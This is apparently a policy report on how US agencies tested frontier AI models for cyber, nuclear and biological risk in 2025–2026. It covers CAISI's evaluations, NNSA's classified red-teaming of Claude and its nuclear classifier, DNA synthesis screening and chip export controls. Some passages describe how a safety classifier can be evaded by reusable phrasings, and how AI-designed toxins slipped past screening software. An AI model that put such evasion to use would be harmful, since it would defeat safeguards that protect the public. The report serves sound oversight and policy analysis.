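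According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the tasks tested. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private software test.

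Later Chinese models were closer to American ones, at least by this measure. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American one from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when testers had it build working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Its safeguards offer limited protection anyway, because whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

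CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, in the test that comes closest to measuring a real attack. They had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No one was defending the network, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organizations and not to a well-run bank.

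### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had by then also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements cover research and testing before and after release, and NIST says they leave room to respond quickly as AI advances.

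CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models, so testing had evidently continued under Trump. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* nevertheless called the announcement, which came about a month after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in widely used software, a sharp reversal of a hands-off policy. Only a handful of detailed reports had been made public by then. The center later stopped publishing altogether, and in August Congress asked why, according to ABC News.

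### Shared expertise without authority

People who know how foreign hackers work, or how a pathogen behaves in a laboratory, are scarce and often hold security clearances. The taskforce lets them stay in their current jobs and help assess models when needed. If the government had set up a new agency instead, Congress would have had to create it, and it would have had to hire from the same small pool.

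But the members' help is voluntary. NIST's founding announcement includes no budget for the taskforce and no requirement that agencies send people, so each member presumably pays for its own staff. After a serious cyberattack, the NSA and CISA would probably want their experts back, even if an important new model still needed testing.

NIST also presented the taskforce as a way to carry out NSM-25, which Trump has since rescinded. According to Roll Call, the House bill on CAISI would authorize money for the center. That would strengthen the position of the taskforce's chair, but a duty on the commerce secretary would not by itself require the NSA or the Energy Department to take part.

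CAISI's lack of power over releases is harder to judge. Developers may be willing to hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed partly because CAISI cannot stop a launch. If it could, they might share less, unless Congress also made testing compulsory. But the 2024 tests did little to challenge the voluntary approach, because o1 performed about as well as models already on the market in most areas. They don't show what a developer would do if testers found something alarming days before an expensive release.

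By July 2026, the most capable American models could build attacks that took full control of the target software in about half of the 41 cases on one benchmark, which made such a finding much more likely. But Trump had already assigned the decision about which models needed special handling to the NSA's director rather than to the taskforce on which the NSA sat.

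## Nuclear weapons knowledge and Energy's national laboratories

In NSM-25, Biden gave testing for nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead of CAISI. The department was the obvious choice because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the people who design American warheads work at two of its laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

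The law would have made it hard to choose anyone else. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and using those materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. The government interprets this to include information that someone without a security clearance works out from library books.

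The government tested that reading in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court settled the question. Similarly, an AI model trained on public text, with no access to secrets, could put together something that the law treats as secret.

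This makes it very difficult for an AI company to test its own model, because the company cannot write the answer key. If a model gives a measurement for some part of a warhead, a university physicist could say whether the number is plausible. Only someone who has seen real designs would know whether it is right, and that person would reveal a secret by confirming it to the company.

In NSM-25, Biden instructed the NNSA to set up computers that could run a model in tests using Restricted Data, automate some of the tests, and let human experts question the model directly. The agency also had to work out how to move a company's model onto those computers legally and securely. It was to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test modified versions, including ones with extra training that might make them more capable. The president was to receive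 a yearly assessment of whether action was needed to keep a model from disclosing Restricted Data. Trump ended these instructions when he rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, but the Atomic Energy Act still applies.

### Classified testing of Claude and the nuclear classifier

The NNSA began this work before Biden told it to. It formed a partnership with Anthropic in February 2024, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on that model's abilities and risks. In April 2024 the agency's staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

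The NNSA's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any version of Claude has given a dangerous answer. Even Anthropic may not know which answers worried the testers, because it runs no tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge itself and the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance".

The partnership's most visible product is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's team read it, and the team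 used it to build the classifier.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic's staff tested the classifier on prompts they modeled on examples from the NNSA. They generated over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

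In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct, Anthropic reported. Those percentages fit together only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. For a set of 300, the results would have been roughly these:

| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (about 220) | About 209 | About 11 |
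| Harmless (about 80) | 0 | About 80 |

The classifier's misses probably aren't random, because a way of asking that gets past it once is likely to work again. If they were random, they might not matter much, since someone planning a weapon would have to ask many questions and each one would be another chance to catch them.

Eighty harmless prompts are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. At that error rate, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, Anthropic's reviewers would get about 20 false alarms for every real case.

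The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic published no error rates for real traffic, and professional testers using deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to spot than a careful adversary.

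Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, considers the exercise security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that Claude was about to reveal warhead designs. It is weaker against the possibility that a model could work out something sensitive from published physics, as the *Progressive* author did, and it gets weaker as models get better at science. The NNSA's tests, which are secret, are the best evidence on who is right.

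### Other developers in 2026

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced doing so.

OpenAI had tested for nuclear risk without the NNSA's classified knowledge, at least in its published work. For o1 in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine experts with industry and government experience to question a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse. It also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, on which the released version beat the older GPT-4o by 20%, and another 87 that required expert and tacit knowledge. These tests can show that a model knows more than its predecessor, but an expert who had worked on real weapons could not lawfully have used Restricted Data to mark its answers.

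By July 2026 the subject had become less prominent. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the new models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI itself, and does not mention nuclear weapons. These priorities may be reasonable, given how hard it is to get enriched uranium or plutonium.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the most likely way for more companies' models to be tested for nuclear weapons knowledge. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. Energy's laboratories could supply the nuclear questions through the TRAINS Taskforce, but whether they have done so is not public.

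The partnership with Anthropic came into doubt in late February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude. Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The review's outcome does not seem to be public.

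An order to stop using Claude does not clearly cover testing whether it is dangerous, but the NNSA needs Anthropic's cooperation and a copy of Claude on a government computer to do that testing. A dispute over military contracts could therefore have interrupted the only publicly known testing of a frontier model for nuclear weapons knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its summary of the model's risks covered chemical and biological weapons and autonomy, which leaves the status of the nuclear testing unclear.

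### Energy as a builder and user of AI

The Energy Department also wants to use AI in its own work. Its laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and hold decades of scientific data, much of it unpublished and useful for training models. In NSM-25, Biden told the department to start a pilot project on training and running AI at frontier scale.

This side of its work has grown quickly under Trump. Early in 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its technology to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the NNSA's third weapons laboratory. The work includes disease research, power grid protection and a program to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. NNSA (2025) announced that by August 2025 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified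 network. Congress has also given Energy $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to build "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*.

Trump brought much of this together in November 2025 under the name Genesis Mission. He directed Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to run parts of their research. The NNSA is taking part, and in June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its staff designed with the help of AI and made partly by 3D printing. According to NNSA (2026), getting from design to flight testing took much less time and cost much less than usual.

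Anthropic is also a Genesis partner. It proposed giving Claude access to fifty years of the department's research and cited the nuclear classifier as an example of its earlier work with the department.

### Promoting and judging the same technology

Congress has dealt with a conflict like this before. In 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private companies, it told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. Critics complained that the commission put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The old commission's research and weapons work passed to another agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department.

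Energy now has a smaller version of the same problem with AI. If NNSA testers found that Claude gave real help with a weapon design, they would embarrass a company their department chose as a partner, and might deprive colleagues of a tool they like. Nobody has shown that this has influenced a test, but the results are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

Reactor regulation provides some evidence that enthusiasm for AI can weaken oversight. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes efforts to loosen long-established nuclear safety practices so that companies can build faster, and to use generative AI to speed up licensing. Reactors are only a loose parallel for frontier models, which, unlike reactors, do not need a license.

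The best defense of Energy's position is that people learn what a model can do by using it. A physicist who uses one every day for weapons problems will know where it makes mistakes and how to get more out of it, which an occasional tester might miss. Testing and using a model also require the same equipment. To test a model against Restricted Data, the NNSA needs a classified computer that can run it, and Los Alamos already has one because its scientists wanted to use OpenAI's models.

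This is persuasive up to a point. Weapons designers who use a model learn how much it helps them, but the danger lies in how much it would help someone who isn't a weapons designer. The NNSA can't measure that from everyday use at Los Alamos and would have to run trials with less expert people.

The NNSA has a strong reason of its own to be honest about a dangerous model, since keeping weapons knowledge secret is one of its oldest duties. Its role is also only advisory, so a biased judgment would do limited damage. The conflict would be more serious if Congress adopted a bill that would place a broader evaluation program in Energy. Either way, having a second agency with cleared staff review the results would be a sensible precaution. NSM-25 partly provided for this by requiring Energy to share its findings with CAISI, but that requirement ended with the memorandum.

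### What other risks lack

Responsibility for nuclear risk is clear largely because the Atomic Energy Act limits who may judge a model's answers. No comparable law covers biology. Scientists publish the genomes of dangerous viruses and the methods for working with them, and most of the experts are at universities, hospitals and companies. Several departments can therefore reasonably claim responsibility for testing for biological risk. In cybersecurity, the NSA has its own secrets, but independent researchers and criminals find software flaws without its help.

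The NNSA's role also rests on its long-standing duty to protect weapons secrets. The agency started testing Claude six months before Biden signed NSM-25, and that duty did not end when Trump rescinded the memorandum. CISA and the NSA likewise have established duties to defend networks, but no department was responsible for anything like loss of control before AI.

The weapons laboratories also have an advantage in funding, because Congress pays for them to maintain the nuclear arsenal and would do so even if AI did not exist. Testing a model adds little cost when their staff already have the clearances and computers, while CAISI has to borrow much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies. Funding alone would not solve the problem in biology, where the National Institutes of Health have a very large research budget but no final authority to decide which models are dangerous.

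Congress could not sensibly extend the nuclear secrecy law to biology, because doctors and vaccine makers need to share what they know about pathogens. The NNSA's approach with Anthropic would be easier to copy. Officials with secret knowledge of a threat can write a list of warning signs that a company's staff are allowed to read, and the company can use it to build its own defenses. That could work for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where government agencies have long experience of what to look for. It would be much harder for loss of control over AI, because no agency has such experience.

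## Biological and chemical weapons risk, spread over many offices

The Energy Department guards nuclear secrets under a law written for that purpose, but the law on disease is piecemeal. The only enforceable legal penalties in federal biosecurity law come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The other safeguards are guidance, conditions on research grants and self-policing by laboratories. No single agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) noted.

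Some of this spread is unavoidable, because a model's advice is only the beginning of a biological attack, and different offices have authority over the places where the later steps happen.

### From a model's advice to a physical agent

Suppose someone asks a model for help in making a dangerous virus. The model might explain published methods or suggest why an experiment failed, and a specialized biological design tool might propose a new genetic sequence. The person still needs the physical genetic material, which laboratories often order online from companies that make DNA to a customer's specification. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer and can make DNA themselves. Next the person has to assemble the material, grow the agent and check that it works, which takes equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. After a release, the government can only detect the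 outbreak, treat people and look for the culprit.

| Step | Control | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting advice or a design | Tests before release; refusals built into the model | CAISI, with help from other agencies; the developer | Voluntary for developers |
| Getting the genetic material | Screening of DNA orders and customers | White House science office, NIST, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, FBI | Covers federally funded buyers only |
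| Working with the agent | Select agent rules; conditions on grants | Health and Human Services, Agriculture, agencies that fund research | Covers listed agents and funded research |
| Preparing an attack | Intelligence and policing | Intelligence agencies, FBI, Homeland Security | A small group leaves few traces |
| Releasing the agent | Disease monitoring and medical response | Health and Human Services, White House pandemic office | Starts after the harm does |

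The path to a chemical weapon is similar, but the controls differ. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker needs a larger quantity and has to buy or make the ingredients. Commerce's BIS collects industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. CISA ran a program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks, but Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023.

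In July 2026, the administration stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also announced stricter review and reporting for other life sciences research. The policy applies to AI only when a project would turn a computer's design into a physical agent. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the project involves an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is to convene an interagency group to monitor how AI and biology are coming together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

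That line makes sense for a policy about laboratories, since a design alone can't infect anyone. But the models that produce the designs are left to the first row of the table, where no office has the power to compel anything.

### DNA synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders is the most developed of these controls. A supplier compares the sequence a customer wants with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The government first recommended this in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, and industry turned the recommendation into standards, which were updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

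Following Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. The framework made screening a condition of federal funding by requiring researchers with life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government mostly relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

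Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel the framework. But on May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. That deadline passed in August 2025 with no new policy. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still could not determine whether a revision existed. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked OSTP whether the administration was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

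One likely reason for the delay is a shortage of staff. Former officials told The Washington Post that a White House biosecurity team of up to 30 people had shrunk until, at times, nobody there worked on the subject full time. A White House official responded that the administration was strengthening a Biden policy that had been inadequate and technically limited.

By then, the companies that a screening law would bind were asking for one. On June 4, 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because without one, suppliers that screen have to compete with suppliers that save money by not screening. Part of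 the appeal for AI companies is that screening puts the burden on other businesses.

The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late, and is much stricter than the 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

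The work is still divided among many offices. NIST writes the standards and tests the screeners, while Health and Human Services and the Agriculture Department keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and agencies that award grants can withhold the money. But because each office has a definite job, which was not true of biological testing under Biden's 2023 executive order, it should be possible to find out whose check failed if a bad order gets through.

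The bigger problem is that the policy binds only people who take federal research money, so a private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding", and a later president can revise the entire policy.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarized further objections that American experts had shared with the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines do not apply to those already in laboratories, and that there are ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Both still considered screening worthwhile.

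AI may also weaken DNA screening. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening software missed. They then patched the software, so the episode is evidence that screening is vulnerable but can be repaired. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work at Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security projects, are more worried about short fragments. They write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of assembling genomes make screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technology undermined it.

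Congress could extend the rules to every buyer. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would address screening, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them early in the next Congress, with Commerce issuing binding rules within a year and NIST testing screeners against AI-designed sequences. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual agreement between the parties but lists congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction among the obstacles. A US law would not bind a foreign company selling to a foreign buyer, although Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

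### Homeland Security's study and the office behind it

Biden's 2023 order also asked Homeland Security to study the whole path from AI model to weapon. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the study in April 2024 and published it that June. The office concluded that AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks for people of every skill level. It also found that limits in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. The office expected benefits too, since AI can help detect and respond to attacks.

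The study mostly surveyed the problem and did not establish how much any particular model helped a novice. But the office had officials who worked on all four kinds of weapon together and had access to intelligence about who might want them. In NSM-25, Biden planned to use that knowledge. He directed Homeland Security to help interpret the results of classified biological and chemical tests, which mean little without some idea of what real attackers lack, and to advise on how to respond.

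Congress created the office in 2018 with a five-year limit, which ran out in December 2023, and then kept it going through spending bills. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed dissolving it and moving its work to other parts of the department. By August 2026, according to the Inquirer, reorganizations had broken up the parts of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responsible for biological threats. Some of the staff presumably do similar work elsewhere, but it is unclear who would write the 2024 study today.

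### DualChem and what it measures

CAISI has meanwhile continued to build tests. On October 28, 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it formed with the center in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

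The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because a chemist might ask one for an ordinary reason, but the answer might also help someone make a weapon. Scale keeps the test data private.

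Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the people who ask such questions are legitimate chemists, and a model that refused them all would be useless. Scale's researchers also expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern, which is more troubling. If that finding holds up, developers have trained their models to detect danger but not to weigh it against benefit.

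The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A model that gets 67% of the questions right may or may not help a novice, who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones. To measure the help directly, testers would have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't, preferably in a laboratory. Scale also sells testing services, and its policy chief told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government wanted. The company lets the government decide what to do with the results.

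### Whether biology has an equivalent of the cyber order

No published directive names the official who would make that decision. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director that role for hacking, but the Federal Register text limits the classified benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under that benchmark. The order does not include Health and Human Services or Energy among the departments it names to design the process.

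CAISI tests models for biological and chemical risk when developers agree, and OSTP's new group is supposed to monitor the field. According to the Inquirer, Politico reported in August 2026 that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Jay Clayton's AI task force could take up biology. Two senators have urged Clayton and OSTP's director to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A classified directive might also assign responsibility for these risks. But none of these bodies is publicly known to have a biological threshold or to have been told to decide when a model has crossed one.

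There is a good case that this matters little. A model cannot infect anyone, AI-generated designs may not work, and the laboratory steps remain difficult. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, told the Post that the worst fears are "a ways out". Testing American models before release also does nothing about Chinese models with weaker safeguards, whereas DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used. The cyber procedure would also work badly here. It gives defenders up to 30 days of early access, which is enough time to repair software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

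People who worry about the gap point first to how much worse a mistake could be. A Rand report described by the Post found that attackers have a large advantage in biology because they can try repeatedly, while defenders have to stop every attempt. Without an official threshold, companies also make the important decisions themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its own "high" level of biological capability. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict. That decision may have been right, but no official is publicly known to have had a duty to check it. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

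The case for relaxing is convincing on where to spend the next dollar, which should probably go to DNA screening. It is less convincing as a reason to have no trigger at all, because it relies on physical barriers that may be getting weaker. Officials need to know how much help the newest models give to judge how quickly to tighten those barriers. CAISI already does some of that testing. It would be fairly cheap to add a named official who must receive the results and say publicly, or at least to Congress, whether a response is needed.

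## Export controls and the unfinished rule on reporting computing power

The Commerce Department can stop a company from exporting a chip, and anyone who willfully exports without a required license from its export control bureau, BIS, can go to prison for up to 20 years. No other department has such a strong legal power over frontier AI. No federal office can, for example, make an AI developer hand over a model for biological testing. But Commerce's power applies to exports, and American developers build and run most of their models in the United States.

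### What BIS can control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction, according to *Authority of the President*, CustomsMobile's online copy of the statute. The commerce secretary exercises most of this power on the president's behalf. An item can be a physical product, software or technical knowledge. An in-country transfer is a change of user or purpose inside a single foreign country. BIS also claims authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

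The Export Control Reform Act has no expiration date, whereas earlier export control laws expired unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Congress also exempted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so BIS can issue a rule that takes effect the same day, and companies have little chance of overturning it in court.

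In principle, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control exports of a model's weights, because they count as software or technology. However, its regulations do not cover published material. BIS could therefore require a license to send secret weights to a data center in Dubai, but not to post equally dangerous weights for anyone to download.

### How the departments settle a license application

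A company that wants to export a controlled chip files an application with BIS describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS staff check whether the buyer is reliable and look at any available intelligence. Under its own regulations, BIS decides applications without other departments "to the maximum extent possible", but Defense, Energy and State may review any they choose. Applications to export advanced chips to China are obvious candidates for review. President Clinton established this procedure in a 1995 executive order.

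| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS approves, denies, returns or refers the application | 9 days |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State each recommend approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant, after hearing all four departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
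| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president | 5 days to appeal |

The periods add up to 90 days, though BIS can pause the count, for example while it consults a foreign government. If the departments agree at the review stage, the application does not go to the Operating Committee. If they disagree, the committee's chair decides without a vote, and a department that objects has to find a Senate-confirmed official willing to sign an appeal. This favors Commerce at first, but the other departments can outvote it at the next two levels.

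Outsiders rarely see this process, and a former chair of the committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, conceded that its closed nature makes it hard for companies to tell which sales are worth pursuing. The other departments' rights are less secure than BIS's power. In the 2018 act, Congress said only that licensing "should be consistent with" Clinton's procedures, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publications site. This wording only states Congress's opinion, so a president could probably rewrite the voting rules by order.

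The departments' votes matter less than the policy they apply. For some products and countries, BIS sets a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant needs an exceptional reason to get a license. If BIS switches to judging each case on its merits, the same four departments may approve sales they would have refused under the presumption of denial.

### The global chip rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an attempt to control where the largest AI data centers could be. It divided countries into groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most countries fell in between and could each import about 50,000 chips through 2027, with larger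 allowances for companies that met security standards.

The rule also contained the first export control on model weights. It applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. One aim was to keep copies of frontier models out of poorly guarded data centers abroad.

Companies had 120 days to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, but on May 13, 2025, two days before they had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Governments such as India's and Switzerland's had objected to their place in the middle group of countries, and Nvidia had objected to losing sales.

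The withdrawal left a gap because BIS had no replacement ready. Export law had long treated renting a computer over the internet differently from shipping one, so a Chinese company could use forbidden chips remotely as long as they stayed in a country such as Malaysia. The January rule indirectly addressed part of this by presuming that a cloud company renting out enough computing power to train a covered model was exporting the model's weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the withdrawal had reopened the loophole. BIS stated on May 31, 2026 that direct sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that administration officials disagreed over whether the rules on these sales had ever had a gap.

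BIS did not formally remove the January 2025 rule until November 19, 2026, when it also removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter.

### Which Nvidia chips China may buy

BIS used such a letter in April 2025 to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the earlier limits for China. The ban lasted until July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the permitted chips. The arrangement was legally questionable because the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a license and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. It brought in little money at first because Chinese officials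 discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS wrote the terms into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a limit somewhat above the H200 but below Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An exporter had to show that American customers would not face a shortage. For each product, the computing power it shipped to China could not exceed half of what it shipped to US customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Bringing them into the country let the government collect its 25% as a tariff on imports from Taiwan rather than a tax on exports to China.

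The regulations rate a chip by its "total processing performance", the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, more than six times as high. The administration went from blocking the H20 to allowing the H200 in nine months.

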